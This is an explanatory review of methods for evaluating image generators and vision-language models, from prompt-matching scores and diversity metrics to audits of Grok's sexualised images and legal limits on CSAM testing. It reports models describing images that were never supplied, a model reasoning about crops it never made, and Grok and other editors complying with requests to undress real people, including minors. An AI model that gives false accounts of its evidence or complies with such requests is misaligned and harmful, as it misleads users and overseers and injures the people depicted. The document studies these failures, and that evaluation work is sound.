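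The overall review did best at judging how well pictures match their prompts. In this review, a VLM assesses the whole picture, explains what is wrong and deducts points. Liang and colleagues designed it because a picture can satisfy every item on a checklist and still look unnatural or illogical. But they also fine-tuned the VLM on experts' reviews, and that training may explain its lead over the checklist as much as assessing the whole picture does.

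Evaluators who use a score to filter pictures, or to reward a model for each one, need evidence that the score is accurate for individual pictures. *KnowVis* (2026) compares its judge with people on each question, on the verdict for each of 480 pictures, and on the ranking of ten generators. Agreement can be high on single questions but much lower on whole pictures, because one wrong answer can make the verdict on a picture wrong.

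### When the score rises and the picture gets worse

Some scores also favour particular kinds of picture. *Guidance Matters* (2026) demonstrates this with a setting called the guidance scale. At each step of removing noise, many generators predict the noise twice, once with the prompt and once without it, and exaggerate the difference:

noise used = noise without prompt + *ω* × (noise with prompt − noise without prompt)

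A larger *ω* pushes the picture harder towards the prompt, but too large a value oversaturates the colours and causes visible defects. The researchers raised *ω* from 5.5 to 20 in Stable Diffusion XL, and most of the scores they tested kept rising. For a picture of an astronaut on a horse, the score from HPS v2, a model of human preferences, was 31.5 at the lowest setting and 32.6 at the highest, although the picture had begun to deteriorate.

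They then invented a method that exploits this but looks like a technical advance. It blanks out random words of the prompt to create a third, weaker noise prediction. On 3,200 prompts, HPS v2 scored its pictures above the ordinary generator's 67% of the time. The researchers calculated that the method had the same effect as raising *ω* from 5.5 to about 8.3. Against an ordinary generator with *ω* set to that value, its win rate was only 47%. They ran the same test on seven published methods, and most lost much of their advantage. One called Z-Sampling still won 72% of the time, down from 91%, so it seems to do something that a higher *ω* doesn't, at least as measured by HPS v2.

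The experiment varied guidance, which affects more than saturation. Stronger guidance can also make a picture match its prompt better, so some of the rise in scores may be deserved. The best evidence that colour matters comes from a method designed to remove oversaturation. HPS v2 gave its pictures the higher score only 18% to 22% of the time, while an aesthetic score computed without the prompt was higher for them about half the time. The researchers suggest that preference models learned to favour vivid colours from people, who tend to like them. If so, checking scores against human choices wouldn't reveal the problem, and an evaluator would have to measure saturation separately or compare methods at the same effective guidance.

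### Diversity

If a generator draws the same young woman every time someone asks for a woman holding two red apples, each picture can pass every check. An evaluator can see the repetition only by looking at several pictures together.

The Vendi Score (2022) measures variety in a set of *n* pictures. A model turns each picture into a vector, and the evaluator fills an *n* × *n* table with the cosine similarity of every pair. Dividing the table by *n* and taking its eigenvalues *λ₁*, …, *λₙ* gives

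Vendi Score = exp(−Σ *λᵢ* log *λᵢ*)

The score works like a count of distinct pictures. If all eight pictures are identical, one eigenvalue is 1 and the rest are 0, so the score is 1. If all eight are completely dissimilar, every eigenvalue is 1/8 and the score is 8. Two groups of four identical pictures, with nothing in common between the groups, score 2.

Whether images count as distinct depends on the vectors, and human judges also need to be told which differences count. In *Benchmarking Diversity in Image Generation via Attribute-Conditional Human Evaluation*, Albuquerque, Ktena and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two sets was more diverse, having built the sets to differ in a particular attribute, such as the material of a chair. With eight pictures per set, people gave the intended answer 26.7% of the time when the question didn't name the attribute, 53.3% when it did, and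 77.9% when they also had to count the variants first. Without the attribute, people couldn't know which differences were supposed to count, so the low first figure doesn't show that they can't see variety.

The researchers then collected 24,591 judgements, including pilot runs, to compare five generators. When people judged one set of images to be more varied than another, the Vendi Score was higher for the same set about 65% of the time, against 50% for guessing. Agreement rose to about 80% when people had counted at least five more variants in one set than in the other. As with prompt matching, the score was more reliable for ranking generators than for comparing individual sets. The automatic rankings sometimes showed differences between generators that the human rankings didn't, or missed differences that they did, but never reversed a human result.

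### Edited pictures

An edit has to make the requested change and leave everything else alone. Suppose a user has a picture of a woman with two red apples and asks for the apples to be made green. A question about the new picture can confirm the apples' colour, but only a comparison with the original can show whether the woman's face has changed.

Ge, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Constantly Improving Image Models Need Constantly Improving Benchmarks*, built such comparisons from social media complaints about GPT-4o's image generator. They measured how much the colour and layout changed between the original and the edit, and how similar the faces were according to a face-recognition model. GPT-4o had the largest colour shift, which matches users' complaints about a yellow tint, and it preserved faces poorly. Yet it clearly won when three VLM judges compared the edited pictures overall. Those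 judges agreed only weakly with five experts who ranked the outputs for 200 prompts (Kendall correlations of 0.05 to 0.12, where 1 is perfect agreement), although the experts also disagreed a good deal among themselves.

These measures cover the whole picture, so they can confuse a requested change with an unwanted one. To separate them, an evaluator can mark the set *U* of pixels that the edit should leave alone and average the change over those pixels only:

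unwanted change = (1 ÷ |*U*|) × Σ |new value − old value|, summed over the pixels in *U*

Suppose the apples fill 5% of the picture. One editor changes them by 100 brightness levels and leaves the rest of the picture unchanged. Another tints the whole picture by 5 levels instead of making the requested edit. The average change over the whole picture is 5 levels in both cases, but outside the apples it is 0 for the first editor and 5 for the second.

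In a pixel comparison, almost every edge will register as a change if the editor shifts the picture by a few pixels, so the evaluator should align the two versions first. Some changes outside the marked area are legitimate, such as a green reflection on the woman's hand. Ignoring differences below a threshold helps with compression noise, but someone may still have to look at the largest differences.

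### Pictures made by code

Some models produce a chart or a web page by writing code. An evaluator who grades only the code is using text as a proxy for the image, and code that contains all the right elements can still produce a bad picture. For example, a bar chart of two values, 92 and 96, might have a vertical axis that starts at 90. The data are correct, but the second bar is three times as tall as the first for a value only 4% higher. Labels can also overlap, or white text can appear on a white background.

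The evaluator therefore has to run the code and inspect what appears, preferably at a fixed window size so that every model gets the same test. One screenshot isn't enough for an interactive page. To test a button that opens a menu, for example, the evaluator has to click it and check the page again.

The code is still worth keeping because it contains the exact values behind a chart, which a VLM might misread from the bars. The rendered image shows whether a reader could understand the chart.

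## Can a model's own account of how it used an image be trusted?

A model that answers a question about an X-ray may write, "I can see a fracture in the left wrist." An evaluator can check the X-ray for the fracture, but the sentence also claims that the model found it by looking. The evaluator can't confirm that from the X-ray, because a model that guessed "fracture" from the wording of the question could write the same sentence and be right about the wrist.

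### Descriptions of images that don't exist

Asadi and colleagues used Phantom-0, a set of 200 questions about images they never supplied, to measure how often models make such claims. The set has ten questions in each of 20 categories, including medical scans, handwriting, birds and satellite views. GPT-5 checked whether each reply mentioned the missing image or expressed any uncertainty, and replies that did neither counted as mirages. A text-only judge is adequate here because there is no image to check. But the mirage count also includes replies that answer from general knowledge without describing a picture, so the rates may be slightly too high.

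The models' average mirage rate was more than 60% on questions without extra instructions. When the researchers added a typical evaluation prompt, which told the model to "base your statements on the visual evidence in the data", the rate rose to between 90% and 100% for most models. Models reported the missing image more often in consumer chat interfaces than through the programming interfaces that evaluators use, but adding the line "Number of attachments: 1" removed most of that advantage. This false line gives a model a reason to answer as if an image were present, but a real system could easily send the same line after an upload fails.

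These rates show that a visual description is weak evidence that a model used the image. Suppose a model would write "I can see a fracture" 90% of the time when using the X-ray and 60% of the time when ignoring it. An evaluator who initially thought it 50% likely that the model had used the X-ray should raise that to only 60% after reading the sentence (0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.6)). The rates don't show that models ignore the images they do receive, and Asadi and colleagues don't claim that.

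A more detailed account isn't much more trustworthy. When asked to identify the tissue on a non-existent slide, GPT-5 described the filtering units of a kidney, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described the branching fibres of heart muscle. Gemini 3 Pro reported exactly 98 people in a non-existent image of a crowd. Contradictions between models, as with the slide, can expose a mirage, but agreement is weak evidence that the image was real, because the models may have learned the same patterns.

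In medicine, those expectations lean towards disease. The researchers asked Gemini 3 Pro to describe and diagnose images that were not provided. They did this 200 times for each of five image types, such as chest X-rays and photographs of moles. Diagnoses of disease outnumbered normal findings and refusals combined, and the common ones included melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment. The prompt asked for a "final diagnosis", which may have encouraged the model to name a disease, and the researchers ran this test on only one model.

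Ahmed and colleagues offer an explanation. Ordinary training never teaches a model what to do without a valid image, so they suppose that it fills the gap with the images it would expect:

*p*(answer | question, no image) = Σ *p*(answer | question, image) × *p̂*(image | question)

The sum runs over possible images, and *p̂* is how likely each image is for that question, based on the model's training. If 70% of the wrist X-rays that go with such questions show a fracture, a model that reads X-rays perfectly would report a fracture 70% of the time when given no X-ray. People tend to collect and write about medical images that show something wrong, which would explain why models lean towards reporting disease. The formula assumes a particular way that models make up for a missing image, and no one has confirmed this by examining a model's internal workings.

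### Missing images in system cards

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a report on the model's safety tests, includes a test of this kind. OpenAI removed every image from CharXiv, a benchmark of questions about charts, and classified replies as deceptive if they misrepresented the model's reasoning or actions. It classified 87% of replies from its older model o3 as deceptive, compared with 9% from gpt-5-thinking, the version of GPT-5 that reasons before it answers.

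OpenAI had trained the new model for this situation by removing important content from some requests, such as the image a question was about, and rewarding the model for admitting that it couldn't complete the task. The improvement is real but may be narrow, because the test closely resembles the training. GPT-5 did much worse when Asadi and colleagues later tested it and other models on Phantom-0. The two sets of figures aren't directly comparable, because the Phantom-0 questions covered many subjects besides charts, some models ran with little or no reasoning, and any confident reply counted as a failure.

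OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes a different way of measuring deception. The company took anonymised conversations with an earlier model, had GPT-5.4 write a new final reply to each, and automatically labelled deceptive behaviour. This gives a better idea of how common deception is in ordinary use. But missing images are presumably rare in such conversations, so a model could handle them badly without much effect on the overall rate. The card also reports that GPT-5.4 was worse than GPT-5.2 at asking for context in health conversations when information might be missing. That test wasn't about images, but it suggests that newer models don't automatically get better at noticing missing information.

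### Looking for mirages inside the model

If the written account is unreliable, the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while producing a reply, might be more informative. *Mirage Probes* tests this with probes, which are small classifiers trained on those numbers. The simplest probe takes a vector of activations *h* and calculates

*P*(mirage) = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*)

where training sets the weights *w* and the constant *b*, and σ converts the result to a probability.

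The probe's labelled examples come from the study's comparison of replies with and without the image. A reply counts as mirage-like if it closely matches the reply given without the image, though the model may still have used the image. It counts as genuine if the model expressed uncertainty or said it couldn't answer when the image was missing. The researchers discarded most of the unclear cases.

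A probe might also learn to recognise the subject of the question instead of the mirage. To prevent this, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini reword each question four times without changing its meaning. They then trained the probes on pairs of replies about the same image, where one wording of the question had produced a mirage-like reply and another a genuine one. As a further control, they trained a Naive Bayes classifier, which uses only the words of the reply.

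The table shows accuracy for two open models after training on the pairs. The test sets were balanced, so guessing would score 50%. The last column comes from probes given the difference between activations with and without the image.

| Model | Benchmark | Words only | Activations | Difference in activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ovis2.5-2B | VQA-RAD | 61.9% | 75.0% | 97.4% |
| | MMMU-Pro | 57.7% | 65.0% | 90.8% |
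| | MedXpertQA | 66.7% | 68.0% | 71.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | VQA-RAD | 59.1% | 72.0% | 96.0% |
| | MMMU-Pro | 54.8% | 57.8% | 79.4% |
| | MedXpertQA | 45.5% | 57.2% | 76.2% |

The strong scores in the last column are close to circular, because the labels come from comparing the model's behaviour with and without the image, and these probes compare its activations in the same two conditions. If the activations without the image include the model's reply, as seems likely, the probes may mostly be detecting replies such as "I can't see an image".

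The ordinary probes give a fairer test, and they beat the word-based classifier in all six rows. But two of the leads are only 1.3 and 3.0 points, on test sets of at most 100 examples. When the researchers trained on unpaired examples instead, the word-based classifier beat these probes on every benchmark for both models. The activations probably contain some information about mirages beyond what the words reveal, but not enough to certify an individual reply.

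The researchers suggest that mirages come in two forms. A model may build something like an internal picture of the absent image and describe that, or it may work out the answer from the text and add visual details that played no part in reaching it. They argue that internal pictures dominate on VQA-RAD, whose questions offer few verbal clues, and that this makes its mirages easier to detect. But when they trained separate probes on questions that seemed to need the image and on those that didn't, accuracy stayed around 60%. If mixing the two forms had been lowering the probes' accuracy, separating the questions should have helped. The researchers present the idea as a hypothesis, and they haven't altered the activations to see whether the model's behaviour changes.

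### Telling the image from the text

A model can also have an image and still credit it with something it read. A doctor's note attached to the X-ray might mention a suspected fracture, and the model might then claim to see one. Hua, Yun and Pavlick (2026), in *Source-Modality Monitoring in Vision-Language Models*, tested whether 11 open VLMs could keep the two sources apart. They paired photographs with captions that described something else, then asked what was in the image or what was in the caption. Their score is

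selectivity = (replies from the requested source − replies from the other source) ÷ valid replies

A model that used the requested source in 90 of 100 valid replies would score 0.8, and one that chose at random would score about 0. Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-32B were nearly perfect, while many smaller models often confused the sources. InstructBLIP-7B, an older model, scored below zero.

A linear probe could perfectly separate image tokens from caption tokens before the language model had processed either. This shows that the information is available, but not that the model uses it. The researchers then removed or swapped the markers that label the image and the caption in three of the better models. Selectivity fell but stayed well above zero even after the swap, so the models rely more on the properties of the tokens than on the markers. Accuracy dropped to about chance on questions about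 the caption but barely changed on questions about the image.

This result is fairly encouraging for the larger models, but the task is easier than explaining a diagnosis. The image and caption always conflicted, and the model only had to report what one of them contained. With the X-ray, the note and image may agree, and the model would have to identify which one led to its answer. An evaluator could test this by putting a false finding in the note and counting how often the model reports seeing it in the image.

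### Crops that an evaluator can inspect

Some models crop or enlarge parts of an image while they reason. These crops are better evidence than a written account because an evaluator can check what each one shows. Hou, Xu and colleagues (2025) did this in *CodeV* for models that search large photographs for small objects. They had GPT-4o judge whether each crop clearly showed anything mentioned in the question, and they counted an answer as faithful if at least one of its crops did.

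DeepEyes, one of the models the researchers tested, answered 84.8% of the questions in V\* correctly, but only 57% of those correct answers had a relevant crop. For Pixel-Reasoner, 43% of correct answers had one. The researchers then trained their own model, CodeV, with an extra reward for useful crops. The table gives percentages of all questions, including those the models got wrong.

| Model | V\*: correct | V\*: correct with a relevant crop | HRBench-8K: correct | HRBench-8K: correct with a relevant crop |
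|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 84.8% | 49.7% | 69.1% | 6.7% |
| Pixel-Reasoner | 79.6% | 34.1% | 68.5% | 7.6% |
| Thyme | 82.7% | 7.0% | 71.2% | 1.2% |
| CodeV | 84.8% | 68.0% | 71.3% | 13.3% |

Thyme scored low for a different reason from the others. It cropped the image in fewer than 10% of its attempts, and it often reasoned as if it had a crop it had never made. Anyone who read only its reasoning would be misled about what it did, and would need to check a log of its actions to find the error.

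For the other models, an irrelevant crop doesn't prove that the answer was a guess. Hou and colleagues suggest that the models often guessed from clues in the text, such as the answer options. But the models also had the whole photograph, and may have found the object there before making a useless crop. GPT-4o could also have missed small objects, especially in the very large images of HRBench-8K. But the test is also lenient, because a crop of half the photograph can pass, and when a question is about two objects, the crop needs to show only one. CodeV's lead also comes partly from its training, in which the reward used nearly the same criterion as the test, although with a different judge.

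### Hiding the evidence

A relevant crop could still be decoration if the model doesn't use it. To find out, Hou and colleagues intercepted the crops on V\* and replaced them before the models saw them. These are the percentages of cases in which something changed when the crop was masked:

| Model | Reasoning changed | Later crops changed | Answer changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 5.8% | 0.0% | 5.2% |
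| Pixel-Reasoner | 39.7% | 18.3% | 2.1% |
| CodeV | 85.9% | 48.9% | 9.6% |

In about 94% of cases, DeepEyes wrote the same reasoning whether or not the crop showed anything. It may write so little after a crop that there is little to change, but its reasoning is clearly poor evidence of what the crop contained. CodeV's reasoning changed far more often, and it frequently tried another crop, but its answer changed less than 10% of the time. The results were similar when the researchers used random noise, a crop from elsewhere in the photograph, or no image at all.

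Hou and colleagues' conclusion that CodeV relies on its crops holds for its reasoning and next steps, but over 90% of its answers didn't depend on the crops. Masking the crop leaves the object visible in the original photograph, so the test can't show whether those answers came from the photograph or the text.

To test a claim about a particular part of an image, an evaluator has to hide that part everywhere. If a model cites a line across the wrist bone, the evaluator can black out that area of the X-ray and ask again. A black rectangle may unsettle the model wherever it is, so the evaluator should also hide an area of the same size elsewhere:

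effect of the cited area = answers changed when it is hidden − answers changed when another area is hidden

If hiding the areas a model cites changes 40% of its answers and hiding other areas changes 10%, the effect is 30 percentage points. A small effect doesn't prove that the model's accounts are false, because other signs of a fracture, such as swelling, may remain visible. A large effect shows that the cited areas matter, but the model's description of what it found there may still be wrong.

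### Training a model to admit that the image is missing

TIDE, the method that Ahmed and colleagues used to teach models to decline blank and wrong images, has two stages. The first trains the connection between the visual encoder and the language model to match each question with the right image out of five. The second pairs each question separately with the right image, a blank one, a wrong one from the same field and a wrong one from another field. The model learns to answer when the image is right and otherwise to say what is wrong.

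The team applied this to ten open models, some with more than one random seed, for 15 runs in all. Before training, the models produced mirages for 45.0% to 88.2% of the blank and wrong images, and afterwards for 2.9% to 18.1%. The caption-based judge tends to overcount mirages, so both ranges are probably too high, but overcounting can't explain such a large fall.

The second stage seems to do most of the work. In a separate set of tests on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the team used only that stage and varied the training examples:

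| Training examples | Mirages: all invalid images | Blank | Wrong, same field | Wrong, other field | Valid images it failed to answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 44.7% | 72.4% | 37.2% | 24.6% | 1.6% |
| Valid images only | 96.4% | 100% | 93.6% | 95.6% | 0% |
| Valid and blank | 61.1% | 0% | 91.6% | 91.6% | 0% |
| Valid images, some with unanswerable questions | 77.3% | 91.2% | 72.0% | 68.8% | 0.4% |
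| All four kinds of image | 6.1% | 0% | 17.0% | 1.4% | 22.2% |

Training on valid images alone made the model produce a mirage almost every time. Adding blank images to the training taught it to recognise only blanks. Training it to refuse unanswerable questions didn't transfer well to invalid images either.

The drawback of TIDE, shown in the last column, is that the model sometimes fails to answer questions with valid images. Across four full runs on Qwen2.5-VL-7B that differed only in random seed, it failed to answer between 3.5% and 25.0% of these questions, and the runs with the fewest mirages had the most failures. One run on InternVL3-8B cut mirages to 2.9%, but the model then failed to answer 44.3% of questions with valid images. A model that wrongly says an image doesn't show what the question is about is also giving a false account of the image, though usually a less dangerous one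 than an invented fracture.

Telling the original Qwen model to decline when the image didn't support an answer reduced mirages to 7.0%, but the model failed on 38.0% of valid questions. A separate program that measures how well an image matches a question did better. When it was used to decide whether to accept an answer, 6.0% of invalid images still led to mirages and 25.8% of valid questions went unanswered. One TIDE run had the same mirage rate and left 29.2% unanswered, but it answered more of the valid questions correctly (45.4% versus 38.4%). The matching program did less well with most of the other models, which had more mirages to begin with. Ahmed and colleagues also tried the released code from *Mirage Probes* as a filter, and it left about twice as many mirages as the second stage of TIDE.

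Learning to decline doesn't seem to make a model better at reading images. On HallusionBench, which tests whether answers depend on what an image shows, accuracy was 56.2% before TIDE and 56.7% after it, a difference well within sampling error.

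## How are harmful images assessed when looking is costly or illegal?

Evaluators often have good reasons not to look at harmful images. One person would need about 730 hours to view 525,000 images at five seconds each, and harmful images can distress the people who view them. Images of child sexual abuse are also illegal to create or possess, even for most people who only want to test whether a model can produce them. Evaluators therefore use a model to assess the images, or they rely on other evidence, such as users' requests or the numbers inside a generator.

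### Three counts of Grok's images

Around New Year 2026, users of the social network X began asking Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to alter photographs of real women and children by removing their clothes or putting them in bikinis. Grok posted the results publicly, so three groups were able to count them.

Bouchaud (2026), in *Grok Unleashed*, collected 20,000 of the images for the research group AI Forensics. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small VLM, recorded whether each image showed a person, how old the person looked, and whether they were in "minimal attire", such as underwear or a bikini. It recorded minimal attire in 53% of the images. Bouchaud reports that checking 100 images by hand confirmed the results.

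For *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), The New York Times analysed 525,000 images. One model identified those containing women, another classified images as sexual or not, and people reviewed a selection. The Times estimated that at least 41% of Grok's images sexualised women, and applied this share to all 4.4 million images that Grok posted over nine days.

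The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit, drew a random sample of 20,000 images. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* gives the count behind its estimate, which was 12,995 sexualised images. The published total implies that Grok posted about 4.62 million images in CCDH's period:

12,995 ÷ 20,000 × 4.62 million ≈ 3.0 million

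| | Bouchaud | Conger and colleagues | CCDH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images examined | 20,000 | 525,000 | 20,000 |
| Dates of those images | 25 December to 1 January | 1 to 7 January | 29 December to 8 January |
| What counted | Anyone in minimal attire | Women in sexual images | Anyone in a sexual position, in revealing clothing such as swimwear, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual |
| Share of images | 53% | At least 41% | 65% |
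| Estimated total | None | At least 1.8 million | 3.0 million |

Much of the gap between 53% and 41% may be because the Times counted only women. In Bouchaud's sample, 81% of the images with minimal attire showed women, so women in minimal attire appeared in 0.53 × 0.81 = 43% of all images. That is close to the Times's figure, but the match could be partly luck. The two sets of images overlap by only a day, and a sexual image isn't the same as an image of someone in a bikini.

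CCDH's figure was probably the highest partly because its definition was the broadest. A fully dressed person in a sexual pose would count for CCDH but not for Bouchaud. A woman in ordinary swimwear on a beach would count for both, but the Times's model might not classify her image as sexual. The different dates may also have affected the figures. Musk shared a Grok image of himself in a bikini on 31 December, and Grok then posted 4.4 million images in nine days, compared with about 312,000 in the nine days before. Bouchaud's period ended on the second day of this surge, and users may have asked for different kinds of images later.

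Sampling error explains almost none of the difference between 53% and 65%, because a random sample of 20,000 is accurate to within about 0.7 percentage points. Classification errors could be much larger. A hand check of 100 images has a margin of error of about ten points either way, so it can't rule out that Gemini missed many images. Checking a larger sample by hand would make it possible to correct the total. Bouchaud's own figures also disagree slightly, since people in 94% of images and minimal attire in 55% of those gives 52%, not 53%.

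It is also unclear how much of CCDH's classification was done by people. MLex's *X's Grok chatbot generated 3 million sexualized deepfakes in 11 days* (2026) calls it AI-assisted, while a CCDH spokesperson quoted in South West Londoner's *Concerns rise over online harm after data reveals scale of sexualised images* calls the sample manually reviewed. Both could be true, but if people reviewed only the images the AI flagged, they would have removed its false alarms without finding anything it missed.

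The figures for children require even more care. Gemini classified 2% of Bouchaud's images, or about 400, as showing someone who looked 18 or younger. This group includes 18-year-olds, who are adults, and young people in any kind of clothing. Bouchaud examined these images by hand and found 30 that showed girls or young women in minimal attire. Reading the 2% as the share of sexualised children would therefore overstate Bouchaud's finding about thirteenfold. CCDH found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample and estimated a total of more than 23,000. With so few cases, sampling error alone gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000, and judging age from a picture adds further uncertainty.

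### What the requests show

Bouchaud also collected 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok in the same eight days, and used Mistral 14B, a language model, to classify the text of each post as a question, a request for an image, or something else. At least a quarter were requests for an image. The report includes a word cloud of these requests, in which "her", "put", "remove", "bikini" and "clothing" are common, but it doesn't give the share that were sexual, so there is no text-based percentage to compare with the 53%.

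These words are good evidence of what many users wanted, but they don't show whether Grok complied or what it drew. A request to put "her" in a bikini could refer to a woman, a child or a cartoon character, and often only the attached picture would show which. Harmless-sounding requests have also produced violent or sexual pictures, which an audit of the requests would miss. A score derived from the prompt wouldn't help either, because a harmful picture would score well for matching a harmful request.

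The text of the posts around an image may also show who asked for it. The image alone can't, because a picture of a woman in a bikini looks the same whether she or a stranger requested it. Bouchaud describes teenagers who posted pictures of themselves with innocent requests, after which other users asked Grok to sexualise the pictures, and it did. Of the replies that mentioned Grok, 97.5% came from someone other than the author of the original post, but these include people who were just asking Grok a question, so the figure isn't the share of edits made without consent.

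Bouchaud collected the posts and the images separately, so the data can't be used to calculate the share of requests for sexualised images that Grok fulfilled. To do that, an evaluator would have to link each request to its result.

The difference between requests and results mattered more once X introduced restrictions. AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) reports that the share of Grok's images on X with people in minimal attire had fallen below 10% by 13–14 January. If users kept asking for such images, an audit of their requests would have missed the improvement. But an audit of public images would have missed the far more explicit images that Grok's website and app could still produce in private. The size of the improvement also depends on which clothing an audit counts. Conger and colleagues found that Grok now largely ignored requests for bikinis but still drew women in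 leotards and one-piece bathing suits.

### Measuring demand and capability separately

Hugging Face is a website where people share AI models and run them in small apps called Spaces. In *Unmoderated by Design*, Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026) studied whether people use it to make sexual images of others without their consent. Unlike with Grok, they couldn't collect a public record of the results, so they ran separate experiments to measure what users wanted and what the models could do.

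To measure demand, the researchers set up image-editing Spaces and recorded what users submitted. The Spaces never produced an image and returned an error message to every user. In a week, they collected 1,081 different requests in 33 languages. Gemma 4, a VLM, classified the requests, and the researchers checked a subset. It labelled 73% as sexual. Of those, 83% (about 655) were requests to undress or otherwise sexualise a person in the uploaded picture, and 6.7% (about 53) targeted a minor.

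Bouchaud and Semenzin seem too confident in calling the 73% a lower bound on the grounds that nothing about their Spaces advertised sexual content. Someone who gets an error message may reword the request and try again, and removing exact duplicates wouldn't catch this. If people who wanted sexual images were more persistent than people who wanted to restore an old photograph, the share of sexual requests would be too high. To protect users' privacy, the researchers didn't record accounts or devices, so nobody can tell how many people sent the 1,081 requests.

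To measure capability, they tested nine models that power leading image-editing Spaces. They gave each one an AI-generated picture of a person, to avoid harming anyone real, and a single plain request to undress the person. Seven complied. The other two might comply on a second attempt, so seven is a minimum.

Neither experiment shows how many harmful images people actually make on Hugging Face. That number is

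harmful images = requests × share that are harmful × share of those that succeed

The demand experiment estimates the second term for the researchers' own Spaces. The capability test suggests that the third could be high, but success with one picture on seven of nine models doesn't show how often people's actual requests would succeed.

Safeguards around a model could lower that rate. The researchers had a language model check for them in the source code of popular Spaces that output images or video. Only 3% showed signs of checking their output, and none checked what users submitted. But code is also a text proxy, and reading it wouldn't reveal safeguards elsewhere, such as inside the model. An August update to *Unmoderated by Design* (2026), AI Forensics' web page for the study, described a prototype that automatically tests Spaces and identifies those that can produce such images. This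 tests the whole app, including any safeguards.

### When the test itself is a crime

Using an artificial picture of a person doesn't solve the problem for child sexual abuse material (CSAM). The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) explains in *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material* that UK law also covers images of children who don't exist. A developer who asks a model for such an image to test whether it refuses could commit a crime if the model produces one. AISI says most companies have therefore had to rely on "indirect and imperfect methods".

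The UK has begun to change this. In November 2025, the House of Lords heard that testers could face prosecution for illegal images they create during testing, and considered a new defence for them (Parallel Parliament, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, 2025). That proposal became section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which received Royal Assent on 29 April 2026. The section covers investigating whether someone made or adapted a technology to create prohibited material, and testing whether it can be used for that purpose. The list of offences also includes some involving extreme pornography and intimate images of adults.

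Section 111, which came into force on 29 June 2026, lets a government minister create the defence through regulations, which Parliament must approve, and authorise particular testers under conditions. The government doesn't appear to have made those regulations yet, and developers in the UK can't use the defence until it does.

The same Act creates an offence of making, possessing or supplying a tool made or adapted to create CSAM, with a maximum sentence of five years. The offence had not come into force by August 2026. Once it does, an outside auditor could break the law by possessing a specialised model, even without running it. The government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026 child sexual abuse material factsheet* says the testing defence could allow relevant organisations to possess such tools for testing.

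US law is also a serious obstacle. Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation without Generation*, say that attempting to generate CSAM is illegal in the US, regardless of intent or success. They cite a paper on evaluating dangerous AI models, which is weak support for a legal claim. Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, give the US definition of CSAM as any visual depiction of sexually explicit conduct involving a person under 18, but note that the status of some AI-generated images is debated. Few developers would want to risk testing a model while that status is unclear. A UK authorisation wouldn't protect them from prosecution in the US.

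### A harmless stand-in

Creţu and colleagues found a legal way to test one proposed safeguard, removing images of children from a generator's training data. Removing only CSAM isn't enough, because a generator that has separately learned to draw children and adult sexual content may be able to combine them. Developers therefore hope that a generator trained without images of children won't be able to draw a child in any setting.

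The researchers tested this with "a child wearing glasses". Like the illegal combination, it combines the concept of a child with another concept, but it is legal to generate and view. They trained generators from scratch on data with and without the filter, then asked people whether the pictures showed a child wearing glasses and how old the child looked. People could therefore judge the images directly, but only for a proxy of the real subject.

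They measured safety by how many attempts a user would need. If each attempt succeeds with probability *r*, the chance of at least one success in *n* independent attempts is

1 − (1 − *r*)^*n*

If a generator succeeds a quarter of the time, a user has a 96% chance of at least one success within 11 attempts. At a success rate of 1%, a 95% chance takes 299 attempts. Each image takes only seconds to generate, so even that would be a minor inconvenience.

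The filter made the generators slightly safer. The team tested at least 20 automatic methods for finding children in the data, and none caught more than 94% of them, which would leave millions of images of children in the largest training sets. After filtering, a user needed at most 12 attempts to have a high chance of getting the stand-in. The children in these images looked at least six years older than those from unfiltered generators, but further training on images of children removed most of this protection. The filter also had side effects, such as making it harder to get a picture of a playground.

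This is good evidence that the filter is leaky, because it works the same way whatever the child is combined with. The number of attempts probably doesn't carry over to CSAM, because children in glasses appear in many ordinary photographs, whereas the illegal combination should be rare or absent in the training data, and a commercial generator may have other safeguards against it. The shift in age may also matter more for CSAM than for the stand-in. If a filter makes a generator draw 17-year-olds instead of 11-year-olds, the 17-year-olds still count as children in both cases, but people would find them harder to tell from adults.

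### Classifying a model without producing an image

A stand-in tests a general weakness, but it can't show whether someone has trained a particular model on CSAM. Suriyakumar and colleagues address this problem for LoRA adaptors, which are small files that change a generator's weights to specialise it in a subject or style. Websites host huge numbers of them. Their creators' labels are an unreliable text proxy, since many adaptors labelled harmless specialise in sexual content.

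The method, called Gaussian probing, uses the fact that many generators start from random noise. It works as follows:

1. Add the adaptor to the generator and feed in a sample of random noise, without a prompt.
2. Let the generator run its usual steps of removing noise, and record the activations in one of its layers at each step.
3. Stop before the stage that would turn the result into a picture.
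4. Repeat with more noise samples and average all the recorded activations.
5. Give the averages to a classifier trained on adaptors whose type is already known.

If Δ is the adaptor, *νⱼ* is one of *m* noise samples, and *Hₜ* is the vector of activations at one of *T* steps, the average is

Φ(Δ) = (1 ÷ *m*) Σⱼ [(1 ÷ *T*) Σₜ *Hₜ*(Δ, *νⱼ*)]

Suppose there are two noise samples and two steps. If one activation has the values 2 and 4 on the first sample and 3 and 7 on the second, its averages are 3 and 5, and its entry in Φ is 4. An adaptor trained on a particular kind of image should shift many of these averages in a characteristic direction, even when the generator is given only noise. The researchers decided not to search for noise that separates the adaptors better, because such noise might lead a generator towards an illegal image and the search might count as intent to make one.

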